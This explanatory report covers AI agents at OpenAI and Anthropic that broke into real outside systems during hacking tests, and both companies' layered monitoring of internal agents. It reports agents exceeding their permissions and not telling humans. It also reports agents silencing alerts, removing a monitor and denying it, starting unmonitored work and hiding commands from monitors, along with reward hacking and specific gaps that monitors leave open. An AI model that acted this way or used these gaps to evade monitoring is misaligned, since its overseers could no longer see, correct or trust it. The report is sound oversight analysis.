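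The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person). But over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part in it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none told one. A developer cannot count on one agent to report another, even when the other is plainly acting outside the task.

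### How independent the investigation was

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, at the end of July. They began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. During a second visit in early August, the investigators traced messages back to their authors and realised that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI later checked and found that they had roughly 30% of it. It then assembled a much fuller set for a third visit on 15 and 16 August, when the investigators discovered false entries in the transcripts. This is the most important finding for anyone who relies on transcripts, and the investigators would have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days.

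OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. These covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers too. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not search the company's systems directly. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated in an earlier proposal for such investigations that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

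There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often took the point of view of the agent being studied, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed the public version to include 30 direct excerpts from chains of thought, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Like METR's earlier review of four companies, the report notes any other removal that the investigators considered important to their conclusions.

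Critics replied that no other industry would call this investigation independent. The company under investigation had chosen the period and the questions, could edit the report and would decide whether to invite anyone back. Some wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like the NTSB's. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, stand by their conclusions but concede part of the criticism. They write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

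The criticism is strongest on the investigation's scope. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled its warnings, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May and on 27 June. Its account is unflattering enough to be credible, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it is complete. The investigators' own account of the agents' behaviour deserves a good deal of trust, because they reached findings that were awkward for OpenAI, and OpenAI twice gave them more data when they asked.

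### The Medicare portal

The intrusion into the Medicare portal dates from 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after discovering it. The delays are ranges because only the month of discovery is available.

OpenAI could tie the discovery to a particular day in June, so some record of the access must have survived, either in its own systems or in the portal's. As in the Philadelphia police case, a 30-day limit on keeping transcripts would have erased the agent's own record before OpenAI knew it needed it.

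The later delay is harder to judge. A company needs time to confirm what its agent did and find the right official to notify, and ten days might be reasonable for that. Forty days would be much harder to defend, because the people running a portal can't check for damage or close a gap they don't know about. Hugging Face had found its intruder without OpenAI's help.

### Delays and failed steps

| Case | Interval | Delay |
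|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First internet access (26 May) to first security alert (27 June) | 32 days |
| Hugging Face | First security alert to OpenAI shutting down the test (19 July) | 22 days |
| Hugging Face | First command run on Hugging Face's servers (11 July) to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 7 days 20 hours |
| Hugging Face | That alert to responders starting to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
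| Hugging Face | First command run on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI telling the company (20 July) | About 9 days |
| Hugging Face | First command run on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's public disclosure (21 July) | About 10 days |
| Medicare | Access (18 June) to discovery (August) | 44–74 days |
| Medicare | Discovery to report to the government (10 September) | 10–40 days |
| Medicare | Access to report to the government | 84 days |

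In the Hugging Face case, capture and preservation mostly worked. The transcripts had gaps and some false entries, but enough survived for outsiders to reconstruct four days of activity by 1,200 agents. Detection only partly worked, because the monitors best suited to the problem were off and it had to rely on a network tool instead.

The most serious failure was in human review on 27 June. An alert reached staff that day, two weeks before the break-in, and they correctly identified the test and the message board but judged that the test could continue. OpenAI has since replayed the attack with newer monitors and reports that they would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in, but an earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it treats an agent's escape as a reason to stop.

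OpenAI's response also fell short both times. On 5 July it repaired the server and restarted the test, and on 19 July it acted slowly. In the five and a half hours before responders began to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials for sensors belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm. An intruder with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the evidence of its own activity.

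The outside check came only after the damage and did not cover OpenAI's response. The law also did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face intrusion seemingly would not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three state AI safety laws.

In the Medicare case, the intrusion went undetected for at least six weeks. The three dates don't show whether a monitor missed the access, an employee dismissed an alert or nobody was monitoring, and each would need a different remedy. To find out which happened, an investigator would need a record of which sessions the monitoring covered, which alerts it sent and who closed them.

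## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents

OpenAI began monitoring employees' coding sessions before March 2026, when it first described its monitors. The monitors were off during the hacking tests that July. Between March and October, the company withdrew one model from internal use and let two outside researchers look for ways around the monitoring. In October, it described a much larger monitoring system.

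### The monitor of March 2026

The March monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most powerful. It received the full record of a coding agent's session, including tool calls and chain of thought, and graded the session by severity. More serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The monitor ran after the agent had acted, so it could prompt someone to repair the damage but could not block an action. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system might eventually check actions before agents take them.

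OpenAI reserved the highest severity level for rare and grave behaviour, such as coherent scheming. Moderate alerts went to its Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. OpenAI found agents that disguised commands to get them past a monitor, called on other copies of themselves to get round a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. It attributed this to models being too eager to finish the job, and reported no sabotage or scheming. That mostly means OpenAI saw no sign of aims that outlasted the task, since an agent that hides a command from a monitor is already working against somebody's wishes.

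In the first five months, no real conversation triggered a top-level alert, and about 1,000 out of tens of millions triggered a moderate one. These figures leave out any misbehaviour the monitor missed. They also don't measure how often real misbehaviour occurred, because many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own staged attacks.

OpenAI had one check on whether its monitor missed cases. Employees could also report agents' bad behaviour, and the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported, along with others they hadn't. This would suggest that the monitor caught nearly all bad behaviour if the two methods were independent, but they probably weren't. Both would catch an agent that wrecks a folder, and both may miss one that quietly changes a number in an experiment.

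The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 30 cases, a monitor that missed one such case in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching them all (0.9^30). A perfect score on 30 reports therefore could not quite rule out a miss rate near 10%, even for the conspicuous failures that employees notice.

Using a powerful model to monitor similar models also carries a risk, because the monitor may have the same faults as the agent. OpenAI responded by running several monitors on each session, including older models. The older models help if they don't have the same fault, but they are also less able to follow complicated deception.

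### A model withdrawn from internal use

On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes a separate problem, involving a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI had not caught in tests before deployment, and OpenAI paused employees' access to it.

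OpenAI's explanation is that persistence gives a model more chances to do something unwanted. If each action had a one in 10,000 chance of being forbidden, an agent would take at least one forbidden action in about 1% of jobs lasting 100 actions, but in about 63% of jobs lasting 10,000. A model could therefore do well on a test made of short tasks and still fail in most long ones. Real failures are unlikely to be this evenly spread, because an agent is more likely to try something forbidden when it is looking for a way round an obstacle.

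OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's behaviour on long tasks. It then returned the model to internal use with a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. A refused request, a second attempt by another route and a change of settings are each ordinary events in programming, but together they may show an agent getting around a restriction. A monitor that checks each action separately could miss this pattern.

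In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who took it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular and useful system for more testing. He also praises the decision and OpenAI's openness about it, but rejects monitoring as a lasting answer to models that knowingly break their instructions to complete a task. He thinks a developer can use such failures to find the underlying fault, but one that only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI changed the model as well as the monitoring, so the criticism applies only partly. How much it applies depends on whether the new training removed the model's tendency to break instructions or only corrected the cases OpenAI had seen.

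### Four layers of review

On 29 October OpenAI described its expanded monitoring system, which has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The checks cover a great deal of traffic at the start and a small part of it at the end, where they take more resources to run.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that searches these numbers for patterns associated with worrying behaviour. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much of this behaviour as possible and accepts many false alarms. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to the next layer.

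OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the later layers found three real problems in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that all the unflagged traffic contained about 60, including 57 that went unseen. The sample would miss most individual bad sessions, since each has only a 5% chance of being included. But an agent that misbehaved in 20 separate sessions would have a 64% chance of having at least one of them sampled.

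Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the training of OpenAI's most advanced models and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to Layer 1. In both cases, Layer 1 checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which matters because a single turn can be very long.

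If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the purpose of a test, and run code in a sealed environment to see what a suspicious program does. OpenAI has two versions of this investigator. The security version looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment version looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

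Layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive work, compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other system records and earlier incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. This works only if the agent cannot alter that evidence. When work skips layer 3, the security investigator at layer 2 can alert people directly.

The order of the layers limits what the system can catch. Network logs come in only after the model reviewer has flagged a session, so an agent whose transcript looks innocent never reaches the stage that might contradict it. For internal coding, the chance that a real problem leads to an alert is roughly

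chance of an alert = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the chance that a layer passes on a real problem that has reached it. OpenAI hasn't published these rates. With invented values of 80%, 90% and 95%, the system as a whole would catch about 68%, which is less than its weakest layer catches alone. OpenAI could reduce this loss by also sending a small random share of sessions directly to layer 3, much as it now samples the traffic that its probes pass over.

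### Coverage and the hours when nobody is called

The system covers every evaluation, reinforcement learning run and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It would now cover the tests that led to the July intrusion.

Coverage is broader than the human response. False alarms are so common that OpenAI can't keep alerts to people switched on around the clock for everything it monitors. Diario TI gives the arrangements as they stood at the end of October:

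| Type of work | When the model reviewer checks it | When an alert can call a person |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | At the end of each turn and when the agent condenses its work | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | The same | Alerts switched off |
| Other monitored traffic | If a probe flags it or it falls in the 5% sample | Working hours |

Where alerts are on, the most urgent usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones automatically pause the work. Delays can be much longer outside working hours. If those hours were nine to five on weekdays, they would cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and an agent that misbehaved at six on a Friday evening could run for 63 hours before anyone received a call. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, though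 this would also halt some harmless work at weekends.

Internal coding, the middle row of the table, is the most worrying case. It is the everyday use that gives agents access to the company's own code, yet a flagged session is recorded without anyone being alerted. Researchers can find the session later and look for patterns, as airlines do with routine flight data. But if an agent deletes a safeguard, the system can stay unprotected until someone reads the report.

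### The September breach and the replay of July

The strongest evidence that the expanded system works comes from a real breach in September 2026. The model in training got out through DNS, the service computers use to look up internet addresses, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. In May, by contrast, agents in training had reached the internet a month before the first security alert. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause in training after the September breach lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

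This event was a fairer test of the monitors than a rehearsal because nobody had designed them around it. But it happened in training, the only kind of work where an alert can wake someone, so it provides little evidence of how quickly OpenAI would respond to an agent on an ordinary coding job. Selection bias is also a problem, because a breach that the monitors missed would not be available for comparison.

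OpenAI also ran its new monitors over the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke in. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop them. According to Diario TI, nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

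Even if the timings are right, OpenAI built the expanded system after it knew what the agents had done, so monitors that catch this incident may still miss the next one. An outsider could test this by mixing incidents that OpenAI had not used to develop the monitors with ordinary sessions, then counting how many of the incidents the monitors caught. Tests on recordings also can't show whether live agents would have noticed the response to an alert and changed their behaviour.

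OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks, artificial transcripts and recorded incidents. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two sister models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this is partly because it tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. It has not published detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the monitors is good enough. Sol also ran some of the agents in the July attack, so the concern raised in March about models monitoring the same or similar models remains.

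### What METR and Redwood Research found

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI required them to be accompanied on site and to work on company devices that never left the building. They assessed an earlier version of the system, as it stood on 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding.

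CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If the same share applied to sessions, between 600,000 and 2.5 million out of every ten million would have been ineligible for monitoring.

OpenAI had given a coverage figure of 99.9% in March. That figure was for internal coding alone, while the later one was for all internal agent traffic from the more powerful models, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A coverage percentage depends heavily on what the developer counts. A company can monitor nearly all of its coding sessions while its agents do a growing share of other work that nobody monitors.

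Eligible traffic could also go unread. The researchers found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have had no review between May and July. They also looked for ways in which an agent could evade the system, and found several:

- An agent could have kept hundreds of its recent actions from the monitor.
- An agent could have put off its own review indefinitely.
- Two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents.
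- A Codex agent could potentially have got past its safety restrictions and used all the permissions of the person running it.

The exercise tested what agents could do in principle, not whether any had done it. It still makes the lack of top-level alerts in March less reassuring, because an agent capable of scheming might also have been able to avoid the monitor. METR's earlier collection of 44 incidents doesn't resolve this doubt, since none of those agents had tried to defeat monitoring.

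OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR repeated this in its first notice on 22 October, then corrected the notice a week later because one fix was still in progress. Neither METR nor Redwood has checked the fixes. No outsider has published a test of the system OpenAI described on 29 October, so the only independent measurements apply to a version that OpenAI has since expanded.

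OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR's earlier review of four companies had disclosed redactions that mattered to its conclusions, but this time the researchers had no right to disclose such redactions independently. A public list of ways to evade a monitor could help an intruder and might end up in the training data for later models. Those risks are a reason to withhold the methods, but a much weaker reason to prevent evaluators from disclosing that OpenAI had removed something. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent, though Reuters has reported that companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

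### The October cases and OpenAI's response

On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol blocked monitoring alerts from reaching people, and three days later OpenAI found that another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had removed a monitor and denied doing so. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that both models were already available to the public and that neither case led to a breach of an outside service.

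OpenAI's internal response was mild, given that the agents had switched off monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither case was rated P0, the highest severity level and the only one that calls the security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically. A severity scale based on visible damage would rate both cases low because nothing had broken, but the harm from a missing monitor depends on what happens afterwards, which may go unnoticed without the monitor. A developer could treat any unauthorised change to monitoring as urgent until someone shows that it was harmless.

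OpenAI also disclosed that the two cases were not isolated. Several times, a monitored agent had launched new work that was not monitored. Any coverage figure may therefore be inaccurate, because work that agents start on their own may be missing from both the number of monitored sessions and the total. A separate record of everything running on the company's computers would give a more reliable total. On 9 November OpenAI introduced a tool, Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* page as a new way "to track and stop AI workloads". If Control Room lists work regardless of which person or agent started it, it could supply that record.

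The most immediate change was to Auto-Review, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI requires for all internal Codex use. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, but it had not prevented either October case. It now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Unlike the March monitor, Auto-Review can block an action, which offers some protection before damage happens. It needs this power because warnings can be overruled. In the job on 3 October, a subordinate agent warned against silencing the alerts, then silenced them when the agent in charge told it to.

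OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, and to shut down automatically any work that falls short. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular risk is acceptably low. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour. A safety case for monitoring might include evidence on the share of work covered, the detection rate on staged attacks and how long a person takes to respond. Automatic shutdown would help enforce the requirement, as long as the monitored agents can't edit the list of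 approved work.

None of these measures explains why the agents did it. OpenAI wants to know whether the models failed to understand that monitoring matters or tend to evade monitoring in particular. It plans to use paired tests, which could, for example, have a safety monitor cause an inconvenience in one test and an unimportant program cause the same inconvenience in the other. If agents removed both equally often, carelessness would be the more likely explanation. OpenAI also plans to restart agents from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine their activations while they make it. The cause affects the remedy, because clearer instructions might be enough for a model that doesn't know why a monitor is there but could teach one that tends to evade monitoring what to avoid.

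### Chain of thought as evidence

Much of this system depends on models writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to read another's reasoning and flag cheating on programming tasks. This worked well because the models stated their plans plainly, sometimes writing "Let's hack" before they cheated. People could not have done the same by reading the code the models produced, since a single task might generate more than 10,000 complex lines.

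The researchers then tried penalising models in training for such thoughts. This removed some but not most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to cheat without writing down their intent. Training can teach this even if nobody intends it, because a model that cheats still scores well if it doesn't reveal the cheating in its chain of thought. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought.

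OpenAI now applies that advice to its monitors. If a monitor flags something during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The monitoring runs separately, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation. Leaving the reward unchanged protects the chain of thought as evidence, but it also means that a model that cheats successfully is still rewarded when a monitor notices. A developer can repair the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward, but the model may already have learned something from cheating. Models may also remain under weaker pressure to avoid alerts, because a company that keeps adjusting its training until the alerts go down may end up favouring models that set off fewer alerts over models that behave better.

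GPT-6 Astra has made the problem more urgent. In its safety document for the model, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, according to Gizmodo. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could cause it to write disproportionately less. Britain's AI Security Institute also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors', according to The Stack.

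Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, that the company did not intend this, and that the model is not thinking in a hidden layer. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale called the loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Her comparison is plausible because the loss could make future incidents harder to investigate. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could rebuild a server, and investigators could work out the agents' goals because the agents had written them down at length. With less reasoning to read, the next investigation would have to infer goals from commands and network traffic, which often fit several explanations.

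The decline affects some of OpenAI's monitoring layers more than others. Probes use activations and the last layer uses network logs, so neither depends entirely on what a model writes. But internal Codex traffic skips the probes, and it reaches the network comparison only if the model reviewer has already flagged it. If shorter reasoning cut the reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 50% in the invented example above, the whole system would catch about 43% of real problems instead of 68%, even with network logs just as good as before. The decline also makes the July replay a less useful guide to Astra, because the agents in those recordings discussed their plans freely.

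Even a short chain of thought can contain an admission, so there is reason not to discard it. In both October cases, the reasoning text showed the agents considering whether to keep the safeguards. If an agent writes that it is exceeding its permissions, a reviewer has a strong reason to investigate. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence of good behaviour, and weaker still if the agent knows that a monitor is reading.

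In an essay published about a day before OpenAI announced Astra's rollout, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In December, OpenAI described monitoring as one of three ways it measures alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

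Apollo Research is due to conduct an external review of the question. Under the agreement of 16 November, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. thezvi lists the four claims the team will assess, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The first claim depends heavily on the second, because finding no attempts in the records is reassuring only if an attempt would have left detectable evidence there.

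## Anthropic's after-the-fact review of internal use

Anthropic also uses AI models to read its agents' transcripts, but in the system it described in a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026, most of the reading happened after the agents had finished their work. The report uses data up to 15 July. Three weeks before publishing it, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. The earliest break-in happened in April, and no monitor had led anyone to it.

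### What the monitors read

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, lists how much each monitor examines. In the table, a completion is one stretch of output from a model, and a scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by running its commands and returning the results.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor sees | Share examined |
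|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | All |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
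| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The Opus 4.6 monitor has wider coverage but doesn't receive the prompt. It could flag an agent writing that it will hide a mistake, but it often couldn't determine whether an engineer had asked for a deletion. The Opus 4.8 monitor can compare the action with the request, and it eventually receives about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds. A second stage then filters out false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers. METR found in October that this human review took place days after the events.

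Both monitors are weaker than the models they check. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says these models include Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic keeps for internal use and considers somewhat more capable. Weaker monitors probably cost less to run over so much text but, like the older models among OpenAI's monitors, are easier to deceive. This became a practical problem in one of the break-ins.

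A separate monitor checks training data for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the assigned task. Diario TI (2026) reports that Anthropic does not train its models against this monitor, for the same reason that OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged after an alert. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview's training and discarded three days of it. One sign was that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

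By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults. The monitors had weaknesses, and human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

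### Work outside the monitored systems

Anthropic says its monitoring covers most high-stakes internal use, but it has not published a percentage. The risk report includes one case involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs.

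People discovered the incident because of the damage it caused. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the permission checks. As rud.is notes, monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

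In another case, one setting turned off both a safeguard and its logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting also stopped the system from logging anything the filters would have flagged, so there was no alert list that reviewers might have noticed was empty. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could later run a classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

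### What a 0.2% sample can find

A sampling rate of 0.2% means that the monitor examines one item in 500. Suppose that k transcripts show a problem and that the system samples each one independently. The chance that it misses any single transcript is 0.998, so

chance of examining at least one = 1 − 0.998^k

This gives about 2% for 10 transcripts, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. The chance passes one half only at 347.

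The monitor can also miss a problem that it examines. If it detects a share r of the problems it examines, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.002r)^k. The table uses the two rates that METR found for Mythos 5, which were 50% without the chain of thought and 1% with it.

| Problem items (k) | Chance that the monitor examines at least one | Chance that it also recognises one, if r = 50% | The same, if r = 1% |
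|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% | 2% |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each recognition were independent. If the monitor accepts an excuse once, it will probably accept the same excuse when the agent repeats it.

The odds also depend on what k counts. The 0.2% seems to apply to single completions, and a long session can contain hundreds. In a hypothetical session of 500 completions, five of which show an agent tampering with a file, the monitor has a 63% chance of seeing at least one completion but only a 1% chance of seeing one of those five. The chance of catching the tampering can be higher because an agent's prompt usually contains its earlier steps. If the tampering happened halfway through and stayed in the history, any of the 250 later completions could reveal it, which raises the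 chance to 39%. That evidence may be lost if the agent condenses its history.

Even when the monitor correctly flags a transcript, a later filter may discard the flag before a person sees it. Anthropic tests its monitors on artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour and reports how often they flag these. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that Anthropic does not report how many of the flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer. Without that number, an outsider cannot calculate how likely the whole system is to catch harmful behaviour.

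### Four break-ins during hacking tests

Anthropic began looking for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and began to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. At least two of the organisations had not noticed anything. The earliest incident had gone undetected for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened.

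The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install code from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and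 Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pressed Anthropic on whether these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth in a group of runs that its first search had missed. It was a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it describes in an assessment published in September. A first pass checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It was possible only because Anthropic generally keeps the records of its tests.

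Anthropic kept its usual misuse monitoring off during the tests to measure what the models could do without it. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to Diario TI, the break-ins were in traffic that Anthropic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If that rate already applied at the time and Anthropic sampled whole runs, the chance of examining at least one of the seven runs was about 1.4%. If it sampled individual completions, the monitor almost certainly examined parts of the runs, because each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In that case, either the monitor failed to recognize the break-ins or the filter after it failed. The break-ins would have been hard to recognize because the task was to attack a computer, so a transcript full of attacks looked like an ordinary test unless the monitor detected that the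 target was real.

### How the models' reasoning misled the reviewers

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind. It now says the incidents involved biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also regrets using what its models had written to make strong claims about what they believed.

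The evidence for the change comes partly from reruns in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript and edited what it could see. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the preceding conversation were much more likely to judge that the system was real. These experiments are better evidence than the chain of thought alone, although they depend on Anthropic's choice of edits and no one outside the company has checked them yet.

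Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Offline monitors that read the chain of thought caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents, and a classifier that stops dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that can intervene during a run reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic already knew what the monitors needed to find, as OpenAI did when it replayed the July attack.

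METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own hacking tests. It built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

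Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and installed a modified version of the classifier in them, designed to avoid rewarding a model for evading it. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained closed until a person could review them. Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal work by agents running on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, a mistake that had contributed to the deleted jobs.

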